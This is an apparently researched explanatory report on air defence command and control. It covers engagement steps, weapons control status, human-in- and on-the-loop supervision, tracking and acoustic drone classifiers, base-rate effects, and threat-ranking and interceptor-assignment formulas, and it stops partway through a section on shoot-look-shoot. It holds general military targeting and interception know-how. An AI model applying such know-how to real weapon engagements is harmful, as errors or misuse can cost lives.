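# AI in Air Defence Command and Control: Decision Support, Automatic Responses and Their Legal and Ethical Limits

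## How does air defence work, and why is there so little time to decide?

Air defence means finding aircraft, drones and missiles in flight and stopping the hostile ones before they reach their targets. It needs sensors, weapons that can shoot down or jam hostile objects, and command and control (C2), which consists of the commanders who hold authority over these forces and the staff, procedures and computer systems they use to exercise it. Artificial intelligence can advise the people who decide, or be part of a response that people set up in advance and a machine then starts by itself. The case for either use rests largely on how little time there is to decide. A cruise missile (a pilotless weapon that flies like a small aircraft, often very low) heading for an airfield illustrates where the time goes.

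### From detection to interception

The U.S. Army's field manual for air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), divides an engagement into six steps: surveil; detect; track and identify; evaluate the threat and assign a weapon; engage; and assess. Other services use different words for much the same actions.

Surveillance is continuous. Detection happens when a sensor picks up something of possible military interest, and for a cruise missile it tends to happen late. *UK's Air Defence C2* (Watling and Kaushal, 2024) describes the traditional division of threats. Ballistic missiles are fast, but they fly high, so radars find them early, and they follow predictable arcs. Aircraft and cruise missiles are slower and can stay low, where radars have trouble finding them. Drones are also hard to detect, because many fly so slowly that a radar's speed filter would normally discard them along with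 other slow-moving objects.

An air defence system turns repeated detections of an object into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) assigns this work to a chain of control centres. Staff at a sensor fusion post combine the data from their own sensors into a local air picture. A second team matches that picture with tracks from outside sources to produce the "recognised air picture", the agreed account of what is flying where. An air control centre uses this picture to direct fighters and ground-based missile units in its area.

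Someone then has to identify the object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. This is separate from classification, which determines what kind of object it is. A correct classification may not show whose side an aircraft is on, since both sides can fly the same type. The U.S. Army prefers positive identification, which relies on evidence from the object itself, such as its appearance or its reply to a coded radio query. When that fails, crews use procedure and judge that an aircraft in the agreed corridor, at the agreed height and time, is probably their own. They usually combine the two methods.

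A commander with identification authority applies written hostile criteria to the result. An aircraft may count as hostile if it starts an attack, appears to be in an attack posture or does not give the right friendly code, which can also happen when a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder. Identification authority normally stays at the highest level that can manage the battle, although NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, now includes AWACS radar aircraft among those who may identify.

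Threat evaluation estimates what the missile is heading for, where it will hit and when. Weapon assignment pairs the missile with a launcher and, if the interceptor needs guidance in flight, with a radar. The decision to fire belongs to the engagement authority, the commander who can permit it. In an American fire control crew, one position manages the air battle and engagement decisions, and others handle surveillance, identification, weapons control and the data links. One person can cover more than one of these jobs on a quiet day, but weapons control alone may need several people in a heavy raid.

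The engagement runs from launch to impact. The crew then assesses whether the target has been destroyed and whether there is time for another shot. If they expect to have no time to check the result before firing again, they can fire two interceptors almost together, which saves seconds but uses more missiles.

### Who may fire, and at what

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against which targets forces may use their weapons. In the U.S. Army manual, the rules for air defence also set the "level of control", meaning which commander or headquarters may authorise an engagement. That level can differ between ballistic missiles, drones and aircraft. Engagement authority begins with the commander of the whole joint force, who may delegate it to subordinates. Under the manual, a commander who delegates authority always keeps the responsibility.

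The level of command that can authorise firing depends heavily on the weapon. A Patriot battery, which fires long-range missiles, typically waits for an order over a voice or data link before it engages an aircraft. Short-range units facing rockets or small drones don't have time to send a request up through several headquarters and wait for a reply, so they fire under standing instructions.

The weapons control status is one of those instructions. A commander sets it for a given area and period, and can set it differently for different kinds of aircraft. Under "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from proper higher authority. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Whoever sets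 the status therefore decides in advance, perhaps hours earlier, whether units may fire at a track they have not been able to identify.

The right of self-defence applies under all three. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, special instructions determine whether that right extends to defending others.

There are also three modes of control. In centralised control, a unit asks permission for each engagement. In decentralised control, it engages on its own while a higher headquarters watches and intervenes only in exceptional cases. The third mode is called "autonomous operations", though the name does not refer to autonomous machines. A unit is in this mode when it has lost all communication with its headquarters and its human commander must fight alone under the last orders received.

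### The NATO system

NATO's members keep their own air defences and connect them to form the NATO Integrated Air and Missile Defence System (NATINAMDS), which NATO (2025) describes as a network of national and NATO sensors, command and control assets and weapons. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) has authority over it. Its predecessor, which dates from 1961, faced one well-understood threat, Soviet manned aircraft from the east. The current system has to defend against attacks from every direction, by anything from small drones to hypersonic missiles.

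SACEUR designates an air and missile defence commander, normally the air component commander. According to NATO doctrine, that officer sets the weapons control procedures and is responsible for the recognised air picture. Three combined air operations centres coordinate and direct the aircraft and air defences. They are at Uedem in Germany, Torrejón in Spain and, since October 2025, Bodø in Norway (The Aviationist, 2025).

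When a nation transfers forces to NATO command, a national representative, known informally as the red card holder, should accompany them and can veto missions that break that nation's restrictions on their use. This veto suits a mission planned the day before, but there is probably too little time to use it when a missile is already in flight. Any national restriction on engaging such a missile would therefore have to be in the orders and system settings beforehand.

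### A worked time budget

The numbers that follow are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and describe no real system.

A cruise missile flies at 250 metres per second. Radar detects it 25 km from the airfield, and the defenders must hit it no closer than 5 km. (The U.S. Army calls this second distance the keep-out range: a successful engagement there still denies the attacker the intended effect.) The missile has 20 km to cover, which takes 80 seconds. The interceptor needs about 6 seconds to fly out to the meeting point. Tracking, identification and the launcher's own reaction take another 40. That leaves about 34 seconds for the decision. In general:

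time to decide = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time − processing time

The 25 km is less pessimistic than it looks, because the Earth's curvature hides low objects from radar. By the usual approximation, a radar antenna 10 metres above flat ground cannot detect a missile at the same height beyond about 26 km, however powerful the radar is.

| Illustrative case | Time until the missile is 5 km away | Left to decide |
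|---|---|---|
| Detected at 25 km, 250 m/s | 80 s | 34 s |
| Detected at 20 km, 250 m/s | 60 s | 14 s |
| Detected at 15 km, 250 m/s | 40 s | none (6 s short) |
| Detected at 25 km, 500 m/s | 40 s | none (6 s short) |
| Detected at 100 km by an airborne radar, 250 m/s | 380 s | 334 s |

Every kilometre of later detection takes away 4 seconds of warning. With detection at 25 km, the margin disappears once the missile flies faster than about 435 metres per second, or 1.3 times the speed of sound. In the last row, a radar aircraft looks down over the horizon and increases the time available from half a minute to more than five minutes. But such aircraft are few, and ground units sometimes shorten their own warning on purpose. The U.S. Army describes keeping radars silent until the last moment of an engagement, because a radar that transmits gives away its position.

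When several missiles arrive at once, the officer has less time to decide on each, even if the computers handle them all in parallel. If four arrive together and one officer decides on them one at a time, the 34 seconds become 8.5 for each. Allowing for a second shot also reduces the time to decide. Suppose the crew needs 4 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, and can then fire again at once. The first interception must happen by second 70, when the missile is still 7.5 km away. The interceptor needs 9 seconds to travel that far, so it must launch by second 61, which cuts the time to decide from 34 seconds to 21.

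Attackers can make identification take longer and shorten the flight time. Watling and Kaushal report that in Ukraine, cruise missiles and quasi-ballistic missiles have released radar decoys, and groups of drones have flown with one drone acting as a decoy. They also describe newer weapons that combine high speed with a fairly low path, whereas older weapons had to trade one for the other.

The officer can't spend all 34 seconds thinking, because they also have to notice the alert, read the display and, under centralised control, request permission and hear the answer. This is one reason the U.S. Army wants engagement authority at the lowest level possible. Handing some of the steps to a machine can also save time.

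### Automation and machine learning

Air defence has used fixed-rule automation for decades. Engineers program the system to mark a track as hostile if, for example, it is faster than a certain speed, is heading for the defended area and gives no friendly reply. In an automatic mode, the system may then fire. An inspector can read such a rule and work out how the system will treat any given track, but the rule may fail in cases the engineers did not foresee.

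In machine learning, the program derives its rule from examples instead of having engineers write it. Engineers collect many recorded tracks, each labelled with the correct answer, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The trained program may pick up differences that no engineer would have thought to specify, such as differences in how birds and small drones move. But the rule now consists of a large set of numbers that people cannot easily read, and it is hard to predict how the program will behave on an object unlike anything in the training data. This is true even if the numbers never change after training and the same input always gives the same output.

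Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, accept automated systems with pre-established rules in command and control, but think the real-time use of machine learning in autonomous systems is "probably not desirable" because its proposals may be unpredictable. They would reconsider after formal testing and validation. Both are retired French air force officers who were working for Airbus Defence and Space, and they offer this as professional judgement, without experimental evidence.

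"Automatic" and "AI" mean different things. A weapon that fires without human approval may contain no machine learning, and a learned model may only suggest a label on an operator's screen.

### In the loop and on the loop

How much control a person keeps is a separate question from the kind of software used. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, so the system launches no interceptor if that person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system may engage by itself while a person supervises, so it can launch an interceptor unless that person stops it.

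One system can work either way because the difference may be only a setting that determines whether the program waits for a command before the last step. The sensors, tracking software and interceptors stay the same. In automatic mode, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. The U.S. Army's "engage hold" order, for example, stops a Patriot or THAAD missile battery from automatically engaging a particular target. The order is mainly used to avoid firing twice at the same object.

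Commanders may change the setting to suit the threat. A ballistic missile's path is unlike that of anything else in the sky, so a person's second look adds less, and there is very little time for one. There is more reason to require a person's approval first when a lone aircraft with no friendly code is flying in airspace that airliners also use. Verney and Vinçotte describe the general tendency: "The faster it goes, the more humans will be 'On the Loop'." They also allow for a human out of the loop, with no intervention at all, in exceptional situations defined beforehand, such as missile defence.

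They see no evident ethical problem with on-the-loop supervision, provided that the AI is trusted and reliable. The time budget suggests that the supervisor must also have time to object. In the first row of the table, the supervisor has 34 seconds to do so. If the missile flies twice as fast, the supervisor has none, even if the system is still set to "on the loop".

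## How can machine learning turn sensor data into a picture of the sky?

Whether an officer approves each engagement or only supervises, the decision starts from tracks on a screen. Software builds these tracks from radar plots, which are single echoes, each with a time, a position and some error. Many plots come from birds, rain, the ground or electronic noise, and the software has to work out which ones belong to the same object. Most of this software uses methods older than machine learning. Learned models are used mainly at the next stage, to determine what the object is.

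### From plots to tracks

Tracking software repeats three steps whenever new plots arrive. It predicts where each known object should be by now, matches the new plots to those predictions, and updates each track with its matching plot. The standard tool for prediction and update is the Kalman filter, which combines a forecast with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. In one dimension:

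new estimate = prediction + gain × (measured position − predicted position)

gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Variance here is the square of the typical error. The cruise missile from the time budget provides an example, again with illustrative numbers. Its track shows it 20,000 metres away and closing at 250 metres per second. The filter therefore predicts a distance of 19,750 metres one second later, with a typical error of 60 metres. The radar then reports a plot at 19,850 metres, with a typical error of 30 metres. The gain is 3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 900), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 19,830 metres. The estimate moves most of the way to the radar's figure because the radar is more accurate than the prediction. If the radar's typical error were 120 metres, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate 19,770 metres.

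The update also reduces the typical error, from 60 metres to about 27 in the first case. The error grows again with the next prediction, since the missile may turn or change speed between measurements. A full filter estimates position and velocity together, using matrices instead of single numbers. In *EchoHawk*, Shulman (2026) simulated a microphone array taking bearings on a moving drone for about three seconds. The raw bearings were off by about 5.7 degrees, and a Kalman filter cut the error to 1.9 degrees.

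Matching plots to tracks is harder when the sky is crowded. The software draws a "gate" around each prediction and considers only the plots inside it. In the example, the plot lies 100 metres from the prediction and the combined typical error is 67 metres, so a gate of three typical errors would include it. But when two aircraft cross, both plots may fall inside both gates. The software can choose the pairing with the smallest total error, or keep several pairings open until later plots show which is right. If it chooses wrongly, the two tracks swap aircraft, and an identification that a crew made a minute earlier may now be attached to the wrong one. Thales, a French company that sells such systems, says in *Artificial Intelligence for command and control centers* that operators must be able to merge or split tracks by hand.

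Starting a track also uses warning time. A single detection may be noise, so the software usually waits for several that fit a plausible path. If the antenna turns once every four seconds and the software requires three detections, eight seconds pass between the first detection and a confirmed track, and the missile covers 2 km in that time.

### Recognising the object

A track shows how an object moves, which may not be enough to tell a small drone from a bird. The two can be similar in size, height and speed, and their echoes can be equally strong. *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* describes a way to tell them apart. Radar measures an object's speed using the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the echo. Spinning propellers and flapping wings add smaller changes, called micro-Doppler, which form different patterns. Engineers can write fixed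 rules to recognise these patterns or train a neural network on labelled echoes.

In half a second, a radar records about four wing-beats from a bird and at least 80 rotor cycles from a drone, according to *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*. That study trained a classifier on 300 samples of each class and tested it on 500. The classifier separated birds from drones about 95% of the time when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, and 99% of the time with a stronger signal. Accuracy in telling three types of drone apart levelled off near 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

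Cameras work poorly at long range, where a drone fills only a few pixels. Luesutthiviboon, de Croon and colleagues (2026) therefore train networks on the object's path over time as well as its appearance. Results also depend heavily on the test footage. *Securing the Skies (2025)*, a survey of anti-drone methods, lists scores of 0.97, 0.68 and 0.50 out of 1 for one camera method on three public collections. The lowest score came from a collection built for telling drones from birds.

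Ukraine has made heavy use of sound to detect drones and cruise missiles. Its two networks, Zvook and Sky Fortress, have microphones in small curved dishes, many of them on phone masts, and use trained models to pick out the engine noise. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a lessons-learned paper from NATO's assistance command for Ukraine, reports that Sky Fortress has about 14,000 sensors, each costing $400 to $1,000. The paper does not represent NATO's official position.

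Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* gives Zvook's range as up to 5 km for a drone and 7 km for a cruise missile. Sound takes about 20 seconds to travel 7 km, and a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 km in that time. A microphone on the airfield would therefore add little warning against a missile. The network is useful because most of its sensors are far out along the route.

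### What recent tests found

In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) used recordings from the Ukrainian front to develop models that recognise small drones by sound. All three are affiliated with Zvook, which supplied more than 300,000 nine-second clips. They trained the models on recordings from field tests away from combat and tuned them on winter recordings, some of which came from combat zones. They then tested the models on spring recordings, all made in combat zones and at new locations.

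On the winter recordings, their best system scored 98.2% on F1, a measure that combines the share of drone clips detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On the spring recordings it scored 82.2%. About 93% of its alarms were still correct, but it detected only 74% of the drone clips, down from 97% in winter. The F1 score of Zvook's existing model fell further, from 96.4% to 69.1%, and the model missed four in ten drone clips in spring.

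The same study shows how much detection depends on having enough training examples. In one experiment the training set had only 441 clips of small drones, all from portable microphones near the ground, and a model trained only on recordings from those microphones found about one drone clip in ten. When the researchers added recordings of helicopters, aeroplanes and larger drones from microphones on towers, the F1 score in the spring test rose from 17% to 50%, although none of the added clips contained a small drone.

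In *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology also used field recordings, though not from combat. They had 71 hours of drone sound and 380 hours of background from their own equipment, plus public collections. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of one-second background segments would trigger a false alarm. At that setting, the detector found about 92% of drone segments in new sessions with familiar equipment, and 82.5% in collections recorded with other microphones in other places. Distance had an even larger effect. The detector found 99% of segments within 50 metres, about half between 100 and 150 metres, and almost none beyond 150 metres.

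Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2025), in *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, combined a small radar with a microphone in an outdoor trial of four drone models. The combined system scored 100% at both detecting drones and identifying the model. When the researchers added heavy artificial noise to the sound, detection fell to 94%, compared with 78% for the microphone alone, and identification fell to 39%. The trial had no separate class for birds.

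The perfect score in Ganganath and colleagues' trial may be too high, because each radar file contained 256 frames and they do not report keeping the frames from one flight together when they divided the data for training and testing. Shulman found that splitting clips from one long recording between training and test data makes a model look better than it is, because neighbouring clips are nearly identical. When he kept each recording entirely in one set or the other, one model's detection rate, at a 5% false-alarm setting, fell from 93.7% to 87.5%.

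### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Ganganath and colleagues trained a network to combine the two sensors. An older method, which Thales also uses alongside Kalman filters, applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence from a drone ÷ chance of this evidence from a bird)

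Suppose one in ten small, slow tracks in an area is a drone and the rest are birds, so the odds that a track is a drone are 1 to 9. The radar detects a pattern that is eight times as common among drones as among birds, which raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance of a drone. A microphone then picks up a sound that is five times as common among drones as among birds, which raises the odds to 40 to 9, or 82%. The microphone alone would have given 36%.

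This multiplication assumes that the sensors make their mistakes independently. A microphone and a radar usually go wrong for different reasons, but two radars of the same type, with software trained on the same data, may both mistake the same gull for a drone. A second report may also be a copy of the first that arrived by another route. If the software counts the copy as a separate report, the stated certainty rises without new evidence.

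### Sharing tracks and sharing echoes

A system can combine only the evidence that reaches it. Link 16, a secure data network that NATO forces use, mostly carries processed information such as friendly positions and tracks. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explains that a Patriot battery or a frigate must turn its own plots into tracks before it can share them, and that it discards as clutter any echoes it can't confirm.

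Suppose three radars each receive a faint echo from the same spot. Each echo is four times as likely to come from a real object as from noise, but each radar starts a track only at a factor of 20 or more. All three therefore discard the echo, and nothing appears on the network. A centre that received all three echoes could multiply the factors to get 64 and start a track, giving the defenders more warning.

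Sharing the echoes is difficult, though, partly because there are far more plots than tracks. ECFR says that exchanging raw data would have overwhelmed the computers available when engineers developed Link 16. The radars must also agree very closely on time and position, or the echoes from one object won't line up. Commercial barriers remain too. In ECFR's example, a French radar may be unable to pass raw data to an Israeli command system because each uses its maker's own software.

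Ukraine's Delta connects many more kinds of source. Volunteers started it in 2014 to get drone reports to artillery crews faster, and it now combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one platform, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Секрет українських перемог*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «ألف عين وأذن» أوكرانية في مواجهة روسيا*, citing Le Monde, puts the number of users at about 250,000. RBC-Ukraine adds that U.S. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate that the American equivalent does not yet join all drones, sensors and weapons in one network. Germany will be Delta's first foreign user, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Takes Its Battlefield-Tested DELTA System Global* reported in November 2026.

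ECFR says that Delta takes in raw data, including radar returns, and finds patterns that no single sensor could reveal. It gives no technical detail, so this is weak evidence that Delta builds air tracks from faint radar echoes. Zvook's software, by contrast, classifies a sound as a threat before sending an alert, which reaches Delta in under 12 seconds. Users also receive the nine-second recording, so they can judge the sound themselves. This gives them more information than a finished track would, but much less than the full stream of sensor data. According to UNITED24 Media, Sky Fortress's acoustic detections are combined with radar data before they reach mobile gun crews on tablets.

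### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of all others. How much a crew should trust an alarm still depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile, called the base rate.

| Per 100,000 tracks | 1 in 1,000 is hostile | Half are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 99 | 49,500 |
| Other tracks wrongly flagged | 999 | 500 |
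| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 99% |
| Hostile tracks missed | 1 | 500 |
| Chance that an unflagged track is hostile | about 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100 |

Both columns use the same classifier. In the first, which resembles peacetime, hostile tracks are so rare that a 1% error rate among harmless tracks produces ten times as many false alarms as true ones. An alarm in those conditions justifies a second check but is a very poor reason to fire. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 9% to about 91%, provided its errors were independent of the first's. This takes time, which crews are more likely to have in peacetime.

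A mass raid is closer to the second column. Ukraine's forces destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles in October 2026, about 260 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. In a raid, nearly every alarm is right, but missed tracks become a serious problem because one in a hundred tracks that the classifier passes as harmless is hostile. The 500 false alarms also matter because some may be the defenders' own fighters, and crews who have just seen a long run of correct alarms have little reason to doubt the next one.

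The base rate can also vary within a raid. A track in the corridor where friendly fighters return is much less likely to be hostile than one crossing the front line with the first wave. A system that applies one base rate to the whole sky will overestimate the chance that a track is hostile in some places and underestimate it in others.

Published error rates also need careful reading. Zvook's operator, Sergeant Marian Sulym, gave its false-alarm rate as about 1.6%, Militarnyi reports, without saying what it is a percentage of. The system is excellent if 1.6% of its alarms are false, but if 1.6% of harmless sounds set it off, it would raise many false alarms even on a quiet night. Reuter and colleagues calculate that one of their own sensors, at the 1% false-alarm setting, produces about 36 false one-second detections an hour. If each detection counted as a separate alarm, a network of 14,000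 such sensors would produce about half a million false alarms an hour. Reuter and colleagues expect a working system to merge detections over time or check them against other sensors before raising an alarm.

In Vilhurin and colleagues' study, 93% of alarms were correct, but that figure also depends on the mix of sounds in the test, where about one clip in 20 contained a small drone. If drones were rarer, a smaller share of the same model's alarms would be correct, even if it performed equally well on each kind of sound.

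### When conditions differ from the training data

The arithmetic so far assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but they were measured on particular data. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders from a NATO-affiliated air power centre in Germany, warn that AI systems may fail unpredictably in conditions outside their training data. In Vilhurin and colleagues' spring test in Ukraine, a change of season and places was enough to lower F1 by 16 points, without any new enemy weapon.

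Real examples of hostile objects are scarce because, according to Thales, armed forces keep data secret, some equipment exists only in small numbers, and munitions don't last long once in use. When Zvook's developers started, Russian missiles made up about 0.1% of their sound collection, according to AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles* (2022). Early versions mistook mooing cows for missile engines, and the team spent a month fixing this. Engineers can fill gaps with simulated data, as Thales proposes, but a simulation contains only the variation its designers thought to include. Even the 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks in the doctoral thesis *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance* come from just two radars in Birmingham.

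Enemy equipment also changes. UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Rolls Out 12+ .50-Cal Turrets to Hunt Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* reports that Kyiv has installed more than 12 automated gun turrets against Russia's faster, jet-powered drones. A model that learned to recognise drones by the sound of a piston engine may have had no suitable examples of a jet to learn from. Smaller changes may do little harm. Davis (2024), in *Mobility Matters*, an article in a U.S. Army air defence journal, says that Russian attempts to alter the sound of their munitions reduced Sky Fortress's accuracy by only 3%, and that retraining restored it after a few detections. Davis gives no test data for this. The claim also covers only one kind of change to known munitions, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an entirely new type.

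A classifier labels an object by its measured features, so a decoy that reproduces the features of a real threat can be labelled as one with a high confidence score. Combining sensors that measure different physical properties makes deception harder, because the decoy must imitate all of those properties. NSATU lists physical decoys and cyberattacks as weaknesses of acoustic networks and recommends linking these networks with radar.

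Jamming, the deliberate transmission of radio noise, affects the tracking stage first. Fewer genuine plots arrive, and their errors grow. The Kalman filter then relies more on its predictions, the gates widen, and more wrong plots fall inside them. Radar jamming doesn't affect microphones, because they don't depend on radar echoes, but their alerts still have to travel over a network that an enemy may disrupt.

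A system's confidence score may reflect none of this. A score is well calibrated if about nine in ten of all the tracks that receive 90% really belong to the stated class. Networks are not automatically well calibrated, and calibration can be lost when conditions change. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, and a 90% score for "hostile" is correct for that mix. The evidence behind that score multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by nine, so where only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the true probability is about 0.9%. An officer who trusted the 90% on the screen would overestimate the probability by a factor of 100, even though the network is working as trained. Thales says an AI-supported command system must provide a reliable confidence score.

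### Type, allegiance and intent

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier may not give a commander enough information to judge whether a drone is hostile or dangerous. Lithuania is fielding Sky Fortress, a network of microphones, to detect drones and cruise missiles. Kaszeta (2026), in *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, notes that Ukrainian drones have allegedly entered the country's airspace after Russian electronic interference confused or diverted them. The network could detect such a drone, and a good model could name its type, but the label would not show that the operator had meant to send it elsewhere. The drone would still be dangerous if it carried a warhead towards a town, even without hostile intent.

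Thales treats inferring intent as a separate step, after detection, tracking and grouping, and this step is also harder to learn from data. Engineers can label a recording "drone" because they know what was flying. They often can't label intent, because once a crew has shot an aircraft down, nobody may ever find out what its pilot was about to do. Crews have shot down airliners even when their systems were tracking them well. Height, heading and speed are still evidence of what an object may do next, and software that ranks threats relies on them.

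## How does software rank threats and assign interceptors?

Threat evaluation ranks tracks by danger, and weapon-target assignment matches interceptors to those tracks. Neither requires machine learning. Researchers have worked on the mathematics of assignment since the 1950s, and many systems in service still use simple fixed rules.

### Ranking the threats

In *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) distinguish the capability to do damage from the intent to do it. An aircraft's type and weapons are evidence of capability. Its heading and altitude are clues to intent, and its speed may be relevant to both.

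The simplest measure of urgency is time to impact, which is distance divided by speed. A cruise missile 20 km away at 250 metres per second arrives in 80 seconds. A drone 5 km away at 40 metres per second takes 125 seconds, so the missile is more urgent although the drone is nearer. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) describes "closest threat first" as the typical rule in older systems. Engineers can define "closest" by distance, which would rank the drone first here, or by time, which would rank the missile first.

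Time to impact makes sense only for an object that is heading for the defended site. For anything else, software calculates the closest point of approach:

time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

Here r is the object's position relative to the site, v is its velocity, and the dot stands for the dot product. Suppose an aircraft is 10 km east and 8 km north of an airfield and flies due west at 250 metres per second. After 40 seconds it reaches its closest point, 8 km from the airfield. If its weapons reach only 3 km, it can't hit the airfield on that course. The calculation assumes a constant course and speed, so the software has to repeat it whenever the track changes.

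The type of object and the value of what it threatens also affect the ranking. Starý and colleagues give a small drone a threat coefficient of 0.2 and a cruise missile 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. A missile heading for a hospital is more urgent than an identical one due to hit an empty field at the same time.

Experienced crews use more evidence than this. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher summarise a series of studies of U.S. Navy air defence personnel, who drew on 18 kinds of evidence but usually needed only 6 to 13 for one aircraft. The six that mattered most were the aircraft's origin, its reply to a coded identification query, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route and its radar emissions. The personnel first guessed the type of aircraft, then compared its behaviour with what they expected of that type. When something didn't fit, they sometimes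 found an explanation for it, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone switched to a different guess.

Liebhaber and Feher describe a program that follows the same process. It starts with a baseline rating for the presumed type and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants and fell within the range of disagreement among the participants. This agreement does not show that the ratings are correct, and a program that imitates crews may also reproduce their reluctance to abandon a first guess.

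Air defence officers told the researchers that a numerical rating implied more precision than a threat judgement has, and that they preferred "high", "medium" or "low". Those labels may work well on a display, but the software that assigns interceptors needs numbers.

### The assignment formula

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, and Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, use versions of the same formula. When each interceptor is listed separately, it reads:

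minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every interceptor j, where each xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1

Here i stands for a threat and j for an interceptor. Vᵢ is the value of threat i, meaning the damage the defenders expect if it gets through. The chance that interceptor j destroys threat i is pᵢⱼ, so the chance that it fails is 1 − pᵢⱼ. The software sets xᵢⱼ to 1 if it assigns interceptor j to threat i and to 0 otherwise. Π multiplies over all interceptors, and any with x = 0 contributes a factor of 1, so the product is the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it. Σ adds the results for all threats, which gives the expected loss, the average damage over many such raids. The condition on the second line prevents the software from using an interceptor twice.

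Suppose missile A is worth 10, missile B is worth 4, and the defenders have three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit.

| Fired at A | Fired at B | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 | 10.11 |

The best plan sends two interceptors to A and one to B. Software can find it by assigning interceptors one at a time, each where it reduces the loss most. The first shot at A saves 7, the first at B saves 2.8, and the second at A saves 2.1, while a second at B would save 0.84. This "greedy" method always finds the best plan when all the interceptors are identical.

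The multiplication assumes that interceptors fail independently. If both interceptors sent to A have the same type of seeker and the same jammer can defeat both, A's chance of surviving two shots may be close to 0.3 instead of 0.09. The true expected loss would then be about 4.2, twice what the software calculated.

### Why exact answers become hard

The greedy method is unreliable when interceptors differ. Suppose a northern and a southern missile would each cause a loss of 10 if not intercepted. A long-range interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping the northern missile and a 0.8 chance of stopping the southern one. A short-range interceptor has a 0.8 chance against the northern missile and 0.1 against the southern one. The greedy method uses the long-range interceptor in the north, where its chance is highest, and the short-range one in the south. The expected loss is 10, but swapping the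 interceptors would reduce it to 4.

Checking every plan would avoid this mistake, but the number of plans grows too quickly. There are 8 ways to divide three interceptors between two threats, and about 10²⁶ ways to divide 20 among 20. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all. Ahuja and colleagues note that mathematicians proved the problem NP-complete in 1986, which means in practice that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast on every case as the numbers grow.

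Most cases are easier than the worst case, though, and some methods can rule out huge groups of plans without examining them. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues solved problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and found nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds to problems that once took hours, using a method that can handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a single snapshot of a raid. A raid that develops over several minutes is harder to plan for, because each decision affects which interceptors and threats remain for the next.

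A model by Norkin, of the Glushkov Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, assigned 65 weapons of three types to 14 targets in 0.19 seconds on a laptop. It left three targets with a 64% to 80% chance of survival, because the weapons worked poorly against them and were more useful against others. Minimising the total threat from surviving targets can produce this result even when one of the neglected targets is a missile that the commander must stop. The model therefore lets planners set a maximum chance of survival for any target.

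### Firing, looking and firing again

Defenders can often do better by firing some interceptors, checking the result and then using the rest, a method known as shoot-look-shoot. In the example, they fire one interceptor at A and one at B, then fire the third at the more valuable survivor.

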